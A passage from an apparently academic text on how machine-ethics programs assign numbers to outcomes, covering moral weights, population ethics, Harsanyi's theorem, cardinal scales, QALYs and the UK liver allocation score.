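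Suppose a town can buy cheaper eggs from a farm that keeps its hens in cages. A hundred people gain 1 unit of welfare each, and a thousand hens lose half a unit each. If the hens' welfare has no weight, the town should buy the eggs. If a hen's unit counts as much as a person's, the loss of 500 outweighs the gain of 100, and the town should not buy them. The verdict changes when a hen's unit has 0.2 times the weight of a person's. The half unit is an estimate of how much each hen suffers, while the weight is a moral claim about how much that suffering matters.

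The same issue arises with future people. Suppose a cheap way of burying waste benefits 100 living people by 10 units each and harms 500 people two centuries from now by 5 units each. With equal weights, the harm is 2,500 and the benefit is 1,000. But if the program discounts future outcomes by 0.5 per cent a year, the harm counts as about 920 and the program approves the burial. Programmers often include such a discount to keep a long sum finite, without meaning to take a position on future generations.

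In a companion essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale, on which humans have stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger preferences than bacteria. It would be simpler to give full weight to every creature above some threshold, such as consciousness, and none to the rest, but he objects that nobody has rigorously defined any of the proposed thresholds. A threshold could also give two nearly identical creatures completely different standing if they fell on opposite sides of it.

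A continuous scale makes it hard to exclude things simpler than bacteria. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees prefers the room to be at that temperature, and would give the preference an extremely tiny weight. It suggests that thwarting ten million thermostats would be better than leaving one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. Any weight above zero still implies that some larger number of thermostats would outweigh the mouse.

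### Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld tries to formalise utilitarianism without assuming a list of who counts. Earlier versions of utilitarianism in economics start from a set of agents whose utility functions are already known. The physical world contains only arrangements of matter, so a formalisation must also specify which arrangements are agents and what they want.

He replaces physics with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each have one of a limited number of states. A fixed rule turns the state of the whole grid at one moment into its state at the next. A history is the full sequence of these states, and histories are the outcomes to be scored. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states at a given moment, so a structure might be a whole animal or a random patch of ground. The score of a history comes from four steps:

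1. For each structure s, consider every possible utility function u, meaning every way of assigning numbers to histories.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to find how probable it is that u is the structure's goal: P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s). Here P(u) is the plausibility of the goal before anyone looks at the structure, and P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would have picked this structure.
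3. Multiply each utility function's score for the history by its probability, and add up the results. This gives the structure's welfare.
4. Add up the welfare of all structures at all times.

A simplified example shows how the second step works. Suppose a thermostat either has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees or has no goal, with starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A chooser who wanted 20 degrees would pick this arrangement of parts with probability 0.009, and one who wanted nothing would pick it with probability 0.001. Multiplying each of these by its starting probability, P(s | u) × P(u), gives 0.0009 in both cases. The probability that the thermostat has the temperature goal is therefore 0.5, and its preference counts at half strength. If that goal's starting probability were 0.01 instead, the preference would count at about 0.08 of full strength.

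So the starting probabilities act as moral weights. Oesterheld calls them ultimately subjective, though he suggests giving a higher probability to simpler goals, meaning those that a shorter computer program can describe. The probability P(s | u) is also unsettled, because it depends on what a rational chooser would do, and philosophers disagree about that.

The scale of each utility function is also a free choice. The utility functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld says he ignores this problem, or hopes that applying the same procedure to every structure is fair enough. The sums are also infinite, and sometimes the total depends on the order of the terms.

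Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues what it wants, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. This is a reason to doubt that Oesterheld can rely on simplicity as much as he needs to. Someone who always takes the stairs may like stairs and be good at getting what they like, or hate stairs and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that no observation can supply. Oesterheld does assume that the chooser is roughly rational, but under that assumption a moth that circles a lamp until it dies would probably count as wanting to be near lamps.

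Nobody can run the formula to see whether it gives sensible answers, because it is incomputable. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. To prevent this, he relies on meaningless structures having no preference between histories. But the sum covers every finite set of cells, so it includes the mouse, the mouse minus one cell, and the mouse minus a different cell. The incomplete versions pursue a mouse's goals nearly as well as the whole mouse does, so it is hard to see what stops a large animal from being counted an enormous number of times.

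In the companion essay, Oesterheld defends maximising preference satisfaction by arguing that if a principle leads somewhere nobody wants to go, a machine that satisfies preferences won't go there. This works for outcomes that nobody wants, but where people disagree, maximising the sum of their preferences can still override a minority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers a single powerful AI that infers everyone's preferences and optimises the aggregate. It objects that such a system would probably be less efficient than more pluralistic arrangements. It also calls the project politically infeasible, because no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI would have an incentive to do so. The second objection, even if correct, would not show that the theory of value is wrong.

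### Impossibility theorems and the single utility function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against giving any single utility function to machines that make high-stakes decisions about human lives. He bases this on theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

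A version of Parfit's best-known puzzle shows how the theorems work. Compare three populations:

| Population | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | The same 10 at 9, and 90 more at 1 | 180 | 1.8 |
| C | The 100 people in B, all at 2 | 200 | 2 |

B seems better than A, because the original ten are all better off and the other ninety have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people exist, they are equally well off, and their total welfare is higher. But to many people A seems better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. No utility function can match all three judgements, because it would have to score A above C, C above B, and B above A.

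Every theory that ranks the three populations must therefore conflict with at least one of the judgements. The total view conflicts with the last, since it ranks C best. The average view conflicts with the first, since it ranks B below A even though B improves ten lives and adds ninety good ones. Philosophers after Parfit, most notably Gustaf Arrhenius, have proved more general theorems from weaker assumptions.

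Eckersley proposes that a machine's objectives should be uncertain. The machine could use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked, or it could spread probability over several complete rankings. He shows that the impossibility theorems then set a minimum amount of uncertainty. In the case above, every complete ranking makes at least one of the three judgements false. The three probabilities of error must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be a third or more.

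A total utilitarian can reply that the theorems only show that our intuitions conflict. If one of the three judgements is mistaken, a single utility function can still be correct, and C may be better than A. This position is consistent, but a builder who adopts it for a powerful machine takes a large risk, because they may have rejected the wrong judgement.

The theorems seem not to matter to a care robot, because it doesn't choose between populations and nothing in the puzzle prevents a utility function from ranking its options. The same could be said of most machines, but it is less convincing for systems that advise on public policy. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (2020) notes that the core questions of population ethics are widely regarded as open, and quotes the philosopher John Broome's warning that "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves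 out". Broome's point is also a problem for Eckersley, because a machine that leaves two outcomes unranked may still have to choose between them.

A more technical argument tells against partial orders. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, start with two careers, artist and banker, and suppose that neither life is better and that they aren't equally good either. Even an artist's life with a small improvement, such as an extra $1,000 in salary, is still not better than a banker's. Now toss a coin to settle the careers of two people:

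| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | First person artist, second person banker | First person banker, second person artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both improved artists | Both bankers |

Each person has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, but Lottery 2 offers the improved artist's life. It seems better overall because it gives each person a better prospect. Yet no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1, since every comparison between them involves weighing artists' lives against bankers' lives. That suggests Lottery 2 isn't better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that the assumption most likely to be wrong is that the two lives can't be ranked.

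They admit that a defender of incomparability can avoid their conclusion by denying that a better lottery must contain some better outcome. This reply is most natural for someone who treats a gap in the ranking as indecision between complete rankings, which is close to Eckersley's second proposal. Suppose the artist's life scores 10 and the improved one 11, while a banker's life scores 5 on one of the machine's complete rankings and 20 on the other. If it scores 5, Lottery 1 is certain to total 15, and Lottery 2 gives 22 or 10, an average of 16. If it scores 20, Lottery 1 totals 30 and Lottery 2 averages 31. A machine that compares the lotteries under each complete ranking will therefore choose Lottery 2, while one that compares them outcome by outcome will rank neither above the other.

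## Putting numbers on outcomes

In the careers example, an artist's life had a score of 10 and a banker's had a score of 5. These scores ranked the two lives, but the machine also added and averaged them, which makes sense only if the gap between 5 and 10 is a definite amount.

### Order and distance

Suppose a machine scores three outcomes 0, 6 and 10. It can bring about the middle outcome for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the machine takes the certain 6. Squaring the scores gives 0, 36 and 100. The outcomes are still in the same order, but the gamble now has an expected value of 50, which is more than 36, so the machine takes the gamble.

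On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful, while on a cardinal scale the sizes of the differences are meaningful too. If the scores are merely ordinal, the squared set is as good as the original, and there is no fact about which option has the higher expected value. If they are cardinal, the two sets are not equivalent, because the middle outcome is 60 per cent of the way from worst to best in the original set and 36 per cent in the squared one.

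JEREMY's user only picks a label, and the program supplies the 2 or the 1. This turns a ranking into distances that the user never specified. If "very pleasurable" scored 1.2, the seaside trip would total 0.96 and the verdict would switch to the garden centre, which totals 1.0. The switching value, meaning the input value at which the verdict changes, is 1.25.

A machine that knows exactly what each option leads to, and judges each outcome as a whole, only needs to rank the outcomes from best to worst. If it multiplies values by probabilities, or adds up values for separate people or goods, it also needs to know how large the differences in value are.

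### Harmless rescalings

A cardinal scale still leaves its maker free to choose a unit and a starting point, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, two sets of scores, u and u′, represent the same cardinal scale when

u′ = a × u + b

for some positive number a and any number b. Doubling 0, 6 and 10 and adding 3 gives 3, 15 and 23. The sure thing is now worth 15 and the gamble 13, so the verdict stands. The probabilities within each option sum to 1, so adding b to every outcome adds exactly b to every option's total.

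The multiplier has to be the same for everything in the sum, because doubling only one person's scores changes how much that person counts. The constant has to be added once to each option's total. Adding it for every consequence or every person can change how the options rank, unless they all have the same number of consequences or people.

Even these rescalings are harmless only for a machine that picks the highest total. HERA's version of double effect compares a total with zero, so subtracting 5 from every total in the trolley case would lower the total for throwing the switch from 4 to −1 and make it forbidden. A rule that accepts any option worth at least 80 per cent of the best one rejects an option worth 80 when the best is worth 120. If every option's value goes up by 100, the rule accepts that option, because 180 is more than 80 per cent of 220, which is 176.

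A prioritarian rule that sums the square roots of welfare levels is also sensitive to the numbers assigned. It favours a policy with welfare levels of 5 and 4 over a less even one with levels of 9 and 1. Adding 10 to every level reverses the verdict, because the roots then sum to about 7.61 for the more even policy and 7.68 for the less even one.

### The lying case rescored

If HERA's modellers had scored survival at 0 in the trolley case, throwing the switch would total −1 and refraining −5, instead of 4 and −4. The utilitarian verdict would not change, because doubling each new total and adding 6 gives the published total, so the two options keep the same ranking. But double effect would then forbid throwing the switch, since saving the five would no longer count as a good consequence for the bystander to intend.

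The lying case is less tidy. Lindner and colleagues scored both health (5) and ill health (−5), but they scored only the presence of Mr Smith's false belief (−1) and not its absence. Let the false belief cost b instead of 1:

| Scoring | Lie | Refrain | The utilitarian principle forbids the lie when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of false belief scores 0, as in HERA | 5 − b | −5 | b is more than 10 |
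| Absence of false belief scores +b | 5 − b | b − 5 | b is more than 5 |
| Absence of false belief and ill health both score 0 | 5 − b | 0 | b is more than 5 |

Only the differences between the options matter. Moving Mr Smith from ill health to health is worth 10 on HERA's scores, because it removes a −5 and adds a 5. Sparing him the false belief is worth only b, because it removes a −b and adds nothing. HERA's scoring therefore counts health twice and belief once. An exchange rate is how much of one good a scoring treats as equal in value to a unit of another. A modeller who writes 5 for health and −1 for the false belief may intend an exchange rate of 5 to 1, but the program uses 10 to 1.

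At b = 1 the lie comes out ahead in every row, so the way outcomes are counted doesn't affect HERA's own verdict. If the modeller instead gave years of believing the junkyard story a 7, the counting method would decide the verdict. To avoid this, the modeller can ask how bad a deception would have to be to cancel the gain from ill health to health, and then check that the differences between the program's numbers match the answer.

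HERA's model also lists Mr Smith's motivation and his exercising as consequences but gives them no score. Adding 2 for the exercise would raise the switching value on the first row from 10 to 12. That would be right only if exercise were good for him apart from the health it produces. Otherwise, the machine would count one benefit twice.

### The zero point

When options differ in how many people exist, a constant added to each person's level no longer cancels out. Two people at level 3 total 6, while three people at level 1.5 total 4.5. Adding 5 to each person's level changes the totals to 16 and 19.5, so the larger group now ranks higher. Any constant above 1.5 reverses the order, because it is added three times in the larger group and only twice in the smaller one.

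Harsanyi (2008) remarks in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that utilitarianism doesn't need different people's scales to have comparable zero points. That holds when the population is fixed, and it also holds for average utilitarianism, since the averages in the example go from 3 and 1.5 to 8 and 6.5 and keep their order. But a total utilitarian choosing between populations of different sizes has to say what zero means.

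Population ethicists usually assign zero to a neutral life, which Bossert, Cato and Kamaga define in *The structure of critical sets* as one that is neither better nor worse, for the person living it, than a life without any experiences. Knowing which lives are better than others isn't enough to identify a neutral one. A builder who gives a machine ratings from a 0-to-10 survey has probably put zero in the wrong place. If a neutral life would be rated 4, then a life rated 3 is slightly worse than neutral, but the machine will count creating it as a gain of 3.

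Some theories also use a critical level, the level at which an extra person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. It can be higher than the neutral level. To score an outcome, these theories subtract the critical level from each person's level and add up the results. With a critical level of 2, the three populations in Parfit's puzzle score 60 for A, −20 for B and 0 for C. The machine therefore ranks A first and avoids the repugnant conclusion, at least in this case. But it must also rank B below A because B contains ninety extra people whose lives are worth living.

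### Scores from gambles

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using gambles to measure the distances between outcomes on a person's preference scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1. The person is then offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they have no preference between the two options. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok scores 0.75. If the endpoints were 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok would score 4, still three quarters of the way up.

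The method presupposes that the person values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when that is so. Preferences among gambles must be complete and transitive, as Hibbard required of preferences among outcomes, and must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that gives B with some probability, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one that gives A with that probability, and otherwise C.

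They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. These scores are unique except for the choice of a and b.

Many people break independence. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in 1953 with a puzzle that works roughly as follows. One of 100 tickets is drawn. People choose between $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Most take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many now prefer the $2,500. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. The first preference requires 34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 33 × u($2,500) + u($0), and the second requires it to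 be smaller, so no set of scores can fit both.

One could make the scores fit these choices by treating "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" as a worse outcome than plain nothing. Hibbard similarly counts broken rules as part of the outcome. Both approaches have the same weakness, since enough redescription will make almost any choice fit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers one set of preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended the idea to a whole society, and many regard his result as the best argument for adding up people's utilities. His aggregation theorem, in the version philosophers now favour, has three premises. The first two are that the four conditions hold for the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person, and for the ranking by how good they are overall. The third, which economists call ex ante Pareto,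 is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that one can choose a utility scale for each person so that the overall value of a prospect is the sum of the individual expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. On a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1, let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry be 0.5. On the overall scale, the outcome scores 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Suppose it scores 0.5 if one gets a banana and the other a coconut, whoever gets the banana. The task is to find the overall score, x, if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

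1. An apple for Ann is as good for her as a 0.6 chance of a banana. So an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Likewise, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts. This is worth 0.5x.
3. Toss it again under different terms. On heads, Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Bob the strawberry. This is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.275.
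4. Each person has the same chances under both sets of terms, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. Therefore x = 0.55, which is 0.3 + 0.25.

The fourth step is the questionable one. Under the first terms Ann and Bob do well or badly together, while under the second terms exactly one of them always ends up with a coconut. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

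Disagreement about the facts also causes problems. Two care-home residents might both want to bet their savings against each other because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each expects to be better off, but a machine that approved the bet for that reason would be making a mistake. *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a forum post on Harsanyi's framework, therefore restricts the theorem to cases where the probabilities are objective or agreed.

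### Utility and well-being

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that even if we accept all three premises, the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because the numbers it adds up may not measure well-being.

Suppose that, for a certain person, a life at well-being level 4 is exactly as good as an even chance of level 16 or level 0. The gamble method then puts the utility of level 4 halfway between the utilities of the other two, so levels 0, 4 and 16 might get utilities of 0, 2 and 4, their square roots. Consider two societies of two such people each, one with levels 16 and 0 and the other with levels 4 and 4. The utilities sum to 4 in both, so the societies tie. Total well-being is 16 in the first and 8 in the second, so a traditional utilitarian would prefer the first. Harsanyi's premises hold throughout, but they give a prioritarian ranking.

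A person's preferences are compatible with measuring their well-being by something other than von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. If a sure thing has an expected utility of 6 and a gamble has 5, squaring those totals gives 36 and 25, which leaves the ranking of the two prospects unchanged. Squaring the outcomes before averaging, as in the earlier example, can reverse the ranking. Sen and Weymark conclude that we can't tell from preferences alone which version measures how well off someone is.

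According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's criticism without examining it much further, while those who worked with utilitarian sums made little effort to reply.

One way to close the gap is to assume that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being. Utility then rises in a straight line with well-being, and Harsanyi's sum becomes a utilitarian one, given equal weights. But this assumption, which philosophers call Bernoulli's hypothesis, implies that a life at level 8 is no better than an even chance of a life at 16 or 0. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk support the hypothesis indirectly. They argue that if everyone's well-being counts alike, Harsanyi's premises imply a single correct attitude to risk for everybody, and that risk neutrality looks privileged because it is symmetrical. Symmetry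 seems a rather weak reason to let someone take such a gamble with their life.

Greaves's more radical reply is that the levels 0, 4 and 16 had no definite meaning to begin with. If one box is "twice the size" of another, that could mean twice the volume or twice the side length. Similarly, "twice as well off" had no precise meaning before decision theory supplied one, and Harsanyi was entitled to supply it. On this view, the dispute with Sen and Weymark is mostly about words. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that two of Harsanyi's defenders, John Broome and Mathias Risse, had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept their proposal.

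Greaves may well be right about the words, but a builder still has to pick a definition, and the choice can change verdicts. Suppose a patient in chronic pain would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death for a cure. With death at 0 and full health at 1, the gamble method scores a year in pain at 0.8. The same patient thinks two years in pain are as good as one healthy year, so the time trade-off method, which health economists also use, scores a year in pain at 0.5. Curing the pain for a year is therefore worth 0.2 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. If the clinic could instead spend the money on a benefit worth 0.3 to someone else, it would help that person under the first method and the patient in pain under the second. Neither method is neutral, since time trade-offs assume that well-being simply adds up over the years.

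### A common unit

Harsanyi's dictionary entry begins with the question of which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Suppose the concert would raise Ann's evening by 0.6 on her own scale and Bob's by 0.9 on his. Each scale has its own arbitrary unit, so Bob's larger number doesn't show that he would enjoy the concert more. If one of Ann's units is worth more than 1.5 of Bob's, the ticket should go to her. Their preferences can't determine how the units compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can rank every option and gamble alike even though one finds the best option wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad.

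This problem didn't show in the fruit example because a banana for Ann and a banana for Bob had the same overall score. If Ann's had scored 0.8 and Bob's 0.2, the sum would have been 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.58. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem therefore yields at most a weighted sum. Equal weights require a separate principle of impartiality, which only makes sense if we can compare one person's well-being with another's. A similar difficulty arises when a machine compares the scores of different moral theories.

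Different rules require different comparisons. A utilitarian sum requires comparing gains and losses, such as Ann's gain from the concert with Bob's. Rawls's rule requires comparing levels, or how well off people are, to identify the worst-off person, regardless of how large anyone's gain is.

In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins argued influentially that utility can't be meaningfully compared between people. Harsanyi replied that people differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that the same psychological laws connect those causes to everyone's utility. Our estimates of those laws are poor, so we'll often be wrong about strangers, but an estimate that can be wrong is still meaningful. Harsanyi admitted that he might have no way to tell whether admirers of some very esoteric abstract art greatly enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

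Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, favours a unit that the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This gives a builder something to measure, but it also gives more weight to sensitive people. If Ann can distinguish twenty steps between a dull evening and a perfect one, and Bob only ten, the machine will count her perfect evening as worth two of his. JEREMY instead uses the same five-point scale for everyone, so a very pleasurable evening is worth 2 to anybody.

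### Capped scales

The scale also stops at −2, the score for anything "very displeasurable". Suppose a care worker can fetch one resident's painkillers now or serve three other residents their tea while it is hot. Serving the tea first leaves one person in agony for an hour, which scores −2. Fetching the painkillers first gives three people cold tea, for a score of −1 each. If every effect is equally likely, JEREMY compares −2 with −3 and recommends serving the tea.

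If agony could score −10, the comparison would be −10 against −3 and the painkillers would come first. The switching value is −3, but JEREMY users can't enter anything below −2, so in this program two mild displeasures always count as much as the worst hour anyone could have.

There is a case for capping the numbers, because otherwise a user who hates cold tea could enter −1,000 and outweigh everyone else in the home. But JEREMY's cap is too tight to leave room for real agony.

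The likelihoods that Anderson and colleagues chose also have a lower limit, 0.2. A one-in-a-thousand risk of agony therefore scores 0.2 × −2 = −0.4, which is worse than the −0.2 for a one-in-five chance of cold tea. With agony at −10 and the true probability, the risk would score −0.01 and be the better choice. Extending the harm scale to −10 but keeping the minimum likelihood at 0.2 would make the error five times as large.

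### Ten injuries and one death

Kolker and colleagues object to planners that maximise a single number. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, for example, ten injuries equal one death, which they write "does not match intuition". Scoring a death at −1,000 raises the number of injuries to a hundred, but as long as both scores are finite and each injury adds the same amount, enough injuries will still outweigh a death.

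A builder could keep the scores of −10 for one injury and −100 for a death but let further injuries count for less, for example by scoring n injuries as −100 × n / (n + 9). Ten injuries would then score about −53, and no number of injuries would reach −100. But the hundred-and-first victim would add less than 0.08 to the harm, where the first added 10, so the machine would give almost no weight to protecting someone if a hundred others were already hurt. It would also still accept a high risk of death to avoid enough injuries, since a hundred certain injuries score about −92, which is worse than the −90 for a 0.9 chance of a death. And a planner that adds up rewards step by step would need to keep a running count of earlier injuries, because the penalty for the next one depends on it.

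Under strict priority, Dreier's method for absolute prohibitions, injuries matter here only when the options tie on deaths. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) build this rule into a program as "utility classes", where any benefit in a higher class outranks every benefit in a lower one. Their example, from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Offering 1,000 apples, or 1,001, doesn't necessarily make the apples more tempting, so they put the holiday in the higher class.

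Strict priority conflicts with continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of the worst outcome be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. A machine that gave strict priority to minimizing expected deaths would not cross the street for the bill. It would also accept a million certain injuries to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a single death, which is the same problem Dreier raises about lies.

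The problem is worse when probabilities are estimated, because two options will almost never have exactly the same estimated risk of death. The tie-break will therefore almost never apply, and in practice injuries will not affect the verdict.

The obvious repair is to treat small differences in the risk of death as ties. Say the machine ignores any difference of less than one in a million, and has three options:

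| Option | Risk of a death | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| P | None | 20 |
| Q | 0.6 in a million | 10 |
| R | 1.2 in a million | None |

Q beats P because their risks count as tied and Q has fewer injuries. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because a difference of 1.2 in a million is too large to ignore, so the machine's preferences are circular. If it started with P, it would swap P for Q, then Q for R, and then pay a small fee to swap R for P. It would end up with the option it started with and less money.

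## Where the numbers come from

The values of −10 for an injury and −100 for a death were only examples. A machine that weighs injuries against deaths needs figures that somebody is prepared to defend, and builders get them from four main sources.

| Source | What the numbers measure | What a builder assumes in using them | How they go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | One team's judgement | The team foresaw how the program would combine the numbers | Nobody else has checked them |
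| An official measure | A defined quantity, such as years of life gained | That quantity is the whole benefit | Benefits outside the definition count for nothing |
| A survey | How often people pick one option over another | Popular choices are good ones, and wide agreement means a large difference in value | The numbers include the public's prejudices and exaggerate small differences that everyone agrees on |
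| A language model's choices | How often the model picks one option over another | The model would choose the same way in other settings | The numbers change with the task |

### Numbers that designers make up

JEREMY's 2 for a great pleasure, HERA's −1 for a false belief and Hibbard's 0.8 for keeping the victim unhurt are all their authors' own choices. An auditor can ask the authors what they meant by a number, but may find that they had no evidence for it and gave it little thought.

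Committees also make up some of the numbers. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) report in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and that a committee often sets these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. In the US exchange they studied, the weight depended partly on which hospital had registered the patient and donor.

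Refusing to assign a number to an outcome doesn't avoid the need to value it. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* discusses how much to spend on protecting schools from earthquakes. Many decision-makers are reluctant to trade money against children's lives explicitly, but those who avoid doing so tend to undervalue the lives. Critics can at least challenge an explicit number, even a made-up one.

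### Quality-adjusted life years

Health services often use a standard measure instead, the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Its scores for states of health come from the gamble method, with death at 0 and full health at 1. A state that people consider worse than death gets a negative score. To value a treatment, an assessor adds up the scores of all the years the patient can expect to live after it and compares the total with the expected total without the treatment.

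Suppose a £36,000 drug gives someone four years at 0.7 instead of two years at 0.5. It adds 4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 QALYs, so it costs £20,000 per QALY. An operation that adds 0.5 QALYs for £5,000 costs £10,000 per QALY, so a health service with a limited budget would pay for the operation first. Many countries use the cost per QALY in roughly this way.

In this sum, a year's value depends only on the state of health, not on who gets the year. One person who gains a healthy year counts the same as ten people who each gain a tenth of one. If a state has a negative score, such as −0.2, keeping someone alive in it for another year lowers the total, even if that patient wants to live.

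The scores also depend on whom the researchers ask. As *Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, most sighted people think going blind would be very bad, because they would have to relearn how to deal with the world. If the scores are based on their answers, critics can object that adjusting for quality of life devalues disabled people's lives.

Suppose sighted people rate a year of blindness at 0.6 and blind people rate it at 0.9. Saving a blind person who has ten years left then counts as 6 or 9 QALYs, compared with 10 for a sighted person. Scoring blindness at 1 would remove the penalty, but then curing it would add nothing. A score of 0.6 makes a cure worth 0.4 QALYs a year, which helps blind people who want one. The same number has to measure both how much a cure is worth and how much the patient's life is worth, and no single value measures both well. The textbook mentions proposals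 to score each person's health from their own reference point. That could separate the two questions, but the same state of health would then have different scores for different people.

### Who gets a liver

The UK uses a different official measure to decide who gets a donated liver. Regional centres used to choose recipients mainly by need. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, has offered livers donated after brain death to patients on a national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from the livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

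For most patients, the order of the list depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to predict how much longer the patient would survive with the transplant. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* explains that one statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list, another predicts survival after a transplant, and the benefit is the difference between the two predictions.

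The designers could have used the first model alone and given the liver to whoever is likely to die soonest without it, or used the second alone and given it to whoever is likely to live longest with it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation of allocation by need, by utility and by benefit, in which the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life across the population.

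But the score stops counting years of life after five. A simplified example with two patients shows how much this can matter:

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without the transplant | 4 | 1 |
| Years of life with the transplant | 30 | 10 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 26 | 9 |
| Gain within five years | 1 | 4 |

On the five-year count, the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient would gain 26 years, nearly three times as many, but 25 of them fall outside the period. Both gains equal 9 years on a 13-year count, and on any longer count the younger patient would get the liver. Five years may be a sensible limit on what a statistical model can predict, but that doesn't mean later years are worth nothing.

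Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that after the score was introduced, livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones. Death rates became equal across the age range, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell, so the scheme achieved part of what its designers wanted. Someone who thinks patients of every age should have the same chance of surviving the wait could regard the shift as an improvement, but someone who wants to save as many years of life as possible would want to know how patients fare after year five.

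The cap was still in place in September 2025, when the scheme was under public review. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups argue that the cap underestimates the benefit to younger people, and they ask the reviewers to give more weight to later years now that more data exist. They also object to how the score uses age, quoting a finding that some older patients who are not ill enough to meet the usual minimum for joining the list have a higher predicted benefit than many severely ill younger patients.

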